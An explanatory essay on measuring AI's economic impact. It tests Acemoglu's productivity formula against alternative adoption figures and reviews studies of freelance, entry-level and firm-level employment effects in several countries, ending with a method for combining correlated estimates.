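The best-known use of this formula is in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which Daron Acemoglu of MIT published in 2024. According to *contra acemoglu on ai*, a critical essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, Acemoglu took from one study that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and from another that using it would be profitable in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports his forecast as less than 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year, or about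 0.7% over ten years. That implies an average cost saving of about 15% (20% × 23% × 15% = 0.7%). GDP would rise by about 1%, according to MIT Sloan.

The 23% was a weak input because it came from a study of computer vision, not chatbots. The table keeps Acemoglu's other two inputs and replaces the 23% with figures an analyst might take from surveys and substitution traces.

| Figure used for the middle term | Value | Productivity gain |
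|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in late 2025, Census Bureau | 18% | 0.5% |
| Relative fall in freelance posts, Demirci and colleagues | 21% | 0.6% |
| Acemoglu's input | 23% | 0.7% |
| AI-assisted work hours, Bick and colleagues, as a share of affected work | 32% | 0.9% |
| Workers using generative AI for their job, Bick and colleagues | 45% | 1.4% |
| Employees whose firm uses AI, Atlanta Fed | 78% | 2.3% |
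| Fall in Stack Overflow questions since November 2022 | 99% | 3.0% |

The highest result is almost six times the lowest, and most of these figures are unsuitable for the formula. An adoption rate counts someone who uses AI for one task in ten as if they used it for all ten. The fall in Stack Overflow questions measures one small activity that chatbots replace unusually well.

Assisted hours are the closest measure to the formula's input. They make up 6.3% of all work hours, and if all of them are in the 20% of work that AI can affect, people use AI in 32% of that work. The 6.3% already exceeds the 4.6% of tasks that Acemoglu expected for the whole decade. But an "assisted" hour may contain only a minute of AI use, and Acemoglu counted only uses that pay for themselves.

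Usage records give a similar figure for one group of jobs. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) cites Anthropic data showing that people made meaningful use of Claude for 33% of computer and mathematical tasks, although AI could in theory help with 94%. That is 35% of the tasks AI could help with, in a field where use is unusually heavy. People may also do some of the rest with another company's AI.

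#### The other two terms

Estimates of the cost saving come mainly from experiments. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. A productivity gain translates into a smaller cost saving. Someone who gets 30% more done in an hour needs 23% less time for the same work, and if wages are 60% of the task's cost, the saving is 14%. With the same wage share, the field experiments imply savings of 8–14% and the controlled trials 10–23%. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so the savings on ordinary work could be smaller. The experiments also tested older models than people use now, so these estimates could be too low.

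The survey by Bick and colleagues, in which workers said AI saved them 2.2% of their hours, provides a cross-check. If wages are 60% of costs, this saves 1.3% across the economy, nearly twice Acemoglu's ten-year forecast. The 1.3% is also higher than the 0.9% in the table, partly because assisted hours leave out the hours that AI has already eliminated. But it depends on workers' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI, and it counts as extra output only if they spend the saved time on something productive. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85% of chatbot users said they moved at least some of the time they saved to other job tasks.

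Better adoption data wouldn't settle the largest disagreements between forecasters. MIT Sloan contrasts Acemoglu's 1% with a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would raise global GDP by 7%, or $7 trillion, over ten years. McKinsey's estimate was $17.1–25.6 trillion a year, which is 17–26% of GDP if $7 trillion is 7%. With Acemoglu's other inputs, the productivity gain would be only 3% even if people used AI in every affected task. So anyone who expects 7% must think that AI affects more of the economy, saves more on each task, or raises output in ways the formula leaves out.

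The LessWrong essay argues that Acemoglu left out AI's most important economic effects. The formula covers savings on work people already do, so it excludes new products and scientific discoveries that nobody would have made without AI. This is a strong objection to treating the 0.7% as a forecast of AI's whole effect, but not to using the formula to estimate cost savings.

### Which measure informs which term

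Substitution traces mostly show which tasks are changing and when. They can correct the first term, which usually comes from judgements of exposure. For example, freelance writing posts fell soon after ChatGPT's release, which is better evidence that AI affects paid writing than a rating of what a language model could do. Surveys and usage records are more useful for estimating the second term, and diffusion models are more useful for projecting it.

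None of the four methods in the table measures the cost saving. Even Stevens's ratio of $0.03 of AI spending to each dollar withdrawn from freelancers doesn't measure it, because the ratio doesn't compare the cost of the same work.

| | Traces | Surveys | Usage records | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Days or weeks for counts, often years for a causal estimate | Weeks to months | Almost none for the company that holds them, often months for outsiders | None, but they need several years of data |
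| Coverage | Activities that people used to do in public or through a market | Whole populations, if enough people reply | One company's tools or customers | The same as the data they are fitted to |
| Causal content | An estimate of substitution, if the comparison group is good | Little, beyond people's own guesses | Little without a comparison group | None |
| Likely bias | Too high if the activity was already declining, too low if AI also affected the comparison group | Too low if people hide or overlook AI use, too high if they want to seem up to date | Too low for total use, too high if inactive accounts count as users | Too low if better AI raises the ceiling, too high if early growth came from enthusiasts |
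| How it fails | The activity almost disappears, or a platform changes its rules | The wording or the mix of respondents changes | Users switch to another tool | Early data fits many ceilings equally well |

### Whether freelance losses predict job losses

Posts for freelance work that AI could do fell by about a fifth relative to posts for other work within months of ChatGPT's release. If ordinary employment later fell too, freelance posts would be an early warning.

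Company employment will probably lag freelance work even if employers and freelance clients react in the same way. Every freelance job is a new hire, so a 21% fall in hiring immediately means 21% fewer jobs. A company with 1,000 employees might lose and replace 300 a year. If it hires 21% fewer people, it takes on 237 and still has 937 employees at the end of the year, a fall of only 6%. The number of young employees should fall faster, because most of them are recent hires.

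#### Young workers in the United States

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found roughly this pattern in the records of ADP, a large payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

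The gap came from reduced hiring, not more people leaving. It was concentrated in occupations where people used Claude to automate tasks rather than to help with them. That makes AI a more plausible cause than a general slowdown in office work, although the Claude data can't show whether these employers used AI.

Education is a serious alternative explanation for young people's weaker employment in occupations exposed to AI. Before adjusting for education, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halved the gap to 9 points, with a 95% interval from a 20-point fall to a 1-point rise. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, but if AI affects graduate jobs most, adjusting for education removes part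 of its effect. The gap was smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and exposed occupations had already followed a different path during the pandemic. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

Freelance posts were a reasonable guide to entry-level hiring in exposed work, but would have been a very poor guide to total employment. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% in the whole sample. This relative loss of about 2% is a tenth of the relative fall in freelance posts.

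The contrast is similar in France. *Generative AI*, an article for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that used AI intensively didn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

#### Two results from Denmark

Exposure scores can't show whether the employers that stopped hiring were the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard could check this by linking a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to government records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, marketing professionals and software developers, whose work resembles the jobs freelancers were losing.

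Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had seen no measurable change in pay or hours relative to those who didn't, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

However, about 40% of workers in the comparison workplaces had used chatbots, even though their employers did nothing to promote them. The outcome data also end in December 2024.

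*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, reaches a different conclusion with data to late 2025. The researchers identified firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and projected each firm's 2021–22 employment trend forward. After two years, employment at these firms had fallen 6% further below trend than at non-adopters, and by late 2025 the gap was 11%.

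The drop in employment came entirely from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, mainly because they hired less. Adopters' employment was about 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below in others, but wages didn't respond to adoption.

The extra year doesn't fully explain why the two Danish studies disagree, since much of the 6% gap should have been visible by the end of 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard classified workplaces by whether they encouraged chatbots in late 2024, so their adopters include workplaces that had only just started. Bonin and colleagues studied only early adopters, which had more time to change their hiring. But two years is a short period for projecting a firm's growth, and if the early adopters had been growing unusually fast after the pandemic, a return to normal would look like an effect of AI. The researchers don't claim that adoption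 caused the gap.

#### Firms that spend more on AI

The study by Kharazian and colleagues, two of whom work for Ramp, suggests the opposite. They linked Ramp's payment records for 21,559 American firms to employment histories that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and compared adopters with firms that adopted later.

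The top third of adopters by spending per employee increased their headcount by 10.2% and their entry-level headcount by 12.0% over the next two years. The other adopters saw no significant change.

The Ramp and ADP studies define "entry-level" differently, which may explain why their results appear to contradict each other. Ramp's study uses Revelio's label, which is based on the seniority of the job and covers 42% of the workforce at the average adopter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at 22- to 25-year-olds, who make up less than 10% of the ADP sample. A 40-year-old sales assistant could count as entry-level in Ramp's study and experienced in the ADP study.

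The growth is also unlikely to be all due to AI. About a third of the adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire staff in the same month. Comparing adopters with later adopters doesn't solve this if the later ones haven't raised their money yet. In 3 of the 11 months the researchers checked before adoption, headcount already differed significantly between the heavy spenders and the comparison firms. The estimated effect reached 57% by the 24th month after adoption, which is hard to attribute to AI tools costing about $34 per employee a month.

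The heavy spenders are also small, with 27 employees on average. A 10.2% increase in headcount across all 1,664 of them would add about 4,500 jobs. The other 3,969 adopters average 193 employees, so a 0.6% fall there would cancel the gain. Kharazian and colleagues estimated a fall of that size for those firms, with a margin of error of about three percentage points in either direction. We therefore can't tell from the study whether adopters as a group gained or lost jobs.

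#### Foreign branches in 41 countries

Studying foreign branches whose parent company adopted AI can reduce this problem, since conditions at one branch are less likely to have driven the parent's decision. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) takes this approach with a sample of 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, inferring adoption from advertisements for jobs that involve generative AI.

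Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that, in data from January 2021 to March 2026, senior employment at adopters rose by 6.7% and junior employment fell by 3%, reducing the junior share of the workforce by 1.9 percentage points. The researchers emphasise that the share fell mainly because senior employment grew. They describe the evidence that total employment grew as only suggestive.

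Job advertisements miss companies that give existing staff a chatbot without hiring anyone to use it. A parent company may also introduce AI as part of a wider reorganisation that changes its branches in other ways. Still, this design handles selection better than a comparison of American start-ups, and its results fit the ADP evidence that juniors do worse than seniors in work exposed to AI.

All of the comparisons between adopters and other firms can show job growth among adopters even when the industry as a whole has lost jobs. If an agency that uses AI takes clients from one that doesn't, the first may hire while the second shrinks.

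### Why lost tasks need not become lost jobs

A freelance post often covers a single task, while an employee has many. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured how much this difference mattered for earlier forms of AI, using data from 2010 to 2023. When the average exposure of an occupation's tasks rose by one standard deviation, the occupation's share of the firm's employment fell by 14.5% over five years. When the concentration of exposure in a few tasks rose by a similar amount, the share rose by 7.5%, because workers could move their effort to their other tasks.

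Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which created more jobs in exposed occupations. After allowing for all these effects, Hampole and colleagues found only small changes in total employment. Generative AI can do a wider range of tasks than the systems they studied, which may leave workers with fewer tasks to move to.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread displacement in ADP's American payroll records up to June 2026. But a fall in entry-level hiring could easily go unnoticed in total employment. In ADP's sample, total employment would be at most 1.2% higher if young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. Unemployment may not rise much either, because many of the young people affected will have taken other work or stayed in education, and people who aren't looking for a job don't count as unemployed.

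Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The lack of widespread job losses up to June 2026 is some evidence against the early end of that forecast, but its five-year window doesn't end until 2030.

### Why replaced activity is a poor guide to output

When a replaced activity falls, measured output can rise, fall or stay the same. For example, a shop with no other suppliers might sell $1,000 of goods and pay a freelancer $100 to describe them, then switch to an American AI service that costs $5.

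| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's sales | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Payment to freelancer | $100 | $0 |
| Payment to AI company | $0 | $5 |
| US GDP if the freelancer is American | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| US GDP if the freelancer is abroad | $900 | $1,000 |

GDP counts final sales minus imports, so payments between businesses in the same country affect who earns the money but not the total. If a US shop pays a US AI company $5 for work it used to pay a freelancer $100 to do, the shop's profit rises by $95, the AI company earns $5 and the freelancer loses $100. If the freelancer is American, US output rises only when she finds other work. If she lives in Bangladesh, US GDP immediately rises by $100 and Bangladesh's falls by the same amount. The freelance platform would show one fewer job post in either case.

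Lower prices complicate this further. If competition forces the shop to pass on its $95 saving, customers spend only $905 on the same goods. Real output hasn't changed, but statisticians who miss the price cut will report that it fell by 9.5%.

Much of what AI replaces was never part of GDP. Volunteers answered questions on Stack Overflow without pay, so GDP didn't fall directly when the questions disappeared. If a hobbyist who used to ask there now pays for a chatbot, the subscription counts towards GDP, even if the answers are no better than the free ones.

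AI uses that don't replace an existing activity can also raise output, but these measures miss them. For example, AI may write extra tests that a programmer would never have written herself, and those tests may prevent a costly failure.

### How forecasters use adoption data

Acemoglu's forecast used an estimate of where AI would be profitable and assumed that companies would adopt it there within ten years, with no separate adoption curve. Arnon applied the same formula in 2025 but based the pace of adoption on earlier digital technologies. Neither forecast used data on the activity that AI replaces.

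Arnon's measure of the affected economy counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. A small change in the ratings near this threshold could therefore move a large occupation in or out of the measure. Evidence of which tasks people already hand to AI would help check such borderline cases.

Some researchers publish adoption data without forecasting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues maintain public indicators of employment by age and exposure, but they decline to predict whether the trends will continue. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) supports such caution with the example of a prominent study that identified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, though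 hiring of younger workers may have slowed.

The choice of survey can greatly change a forecast's starting point. Smith (2026), in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, reports that two thirds of firms in the Dallas Fed's survey of Texas businesses used AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier. The Census Bureau's national figure was still no more than 20%. Texas firms are unlikely to use AI at three times the rate of firms elsewhere, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the surveys.

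### Combining sources that share biases

Averaging many estimates makes a forecast more accurate only if their errors differ. Several of the sources on AI use have the same weaknesses:

- Stack Overflow's question counts and its developer survey both depend on who still visits the site.
- All three browsing studies used Comscore's desktop panel.
- Ramp's AI Index, Stevens's freelance study and the study of headcount all describe Ramp's customers.

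If *n* estimates have the same typical error σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then:

**typical error of the average = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)**

If five estimates are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average is typically wrong by 8.2 points, and adding any number of similar estimates can't reduce that below 7.7. A sixth study of Ramp's customers would therefore improve the average much less than a first study of another company's customers.

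An analyst could combine the sources as follows:

1. Choose one quantity, such as the share of affected work hours in which people use AI, and convert every source to it. Discard a source if the conversion is mostly guesswork.
2. Group the sources that share data, respondents or a comparison group, and combine those first, so that each group counts roughly once.
3. Adjust for known biases before averaging. If every source in a group misses people who use AI secretly, their average will miss them too.
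4. Look for sources with opposite biases. A business survey that overlooks employees' own use and an executive survey that exaggerates it may give a lower and an upper limit, but two surveys that both overlook it can't.
5. Use traces to test the result. If the combined estimate shows a jump in AI use for writing, freelance writing posts should fall relative to other posts. If they don't, the analyst should check whether the new use replaced anything or whether one of the sources is wrong.
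6. Put the whole range into the impact formula, and publish a forecast of the next survey result or job count before it comes out.

For mid-2026, the survey of assisted hours suggests that people used AI in about 32% of affected work. Workplace monitoring suggests that respondents overstate their use, so an analyst might halve that figure for a lower limit of 16% and use the 35% from Claude's records of computing tasks as an upper limit. The experiments suggest cost savings of 8% to 23%. With affected tasks making up 20% of costs, the productivity gain is between 0.3% and 1.6%. Even if the analyst knew the exact share of affected work done with AI, the highest estimate would be almost three times the lowest because the cost saving is uncertain.
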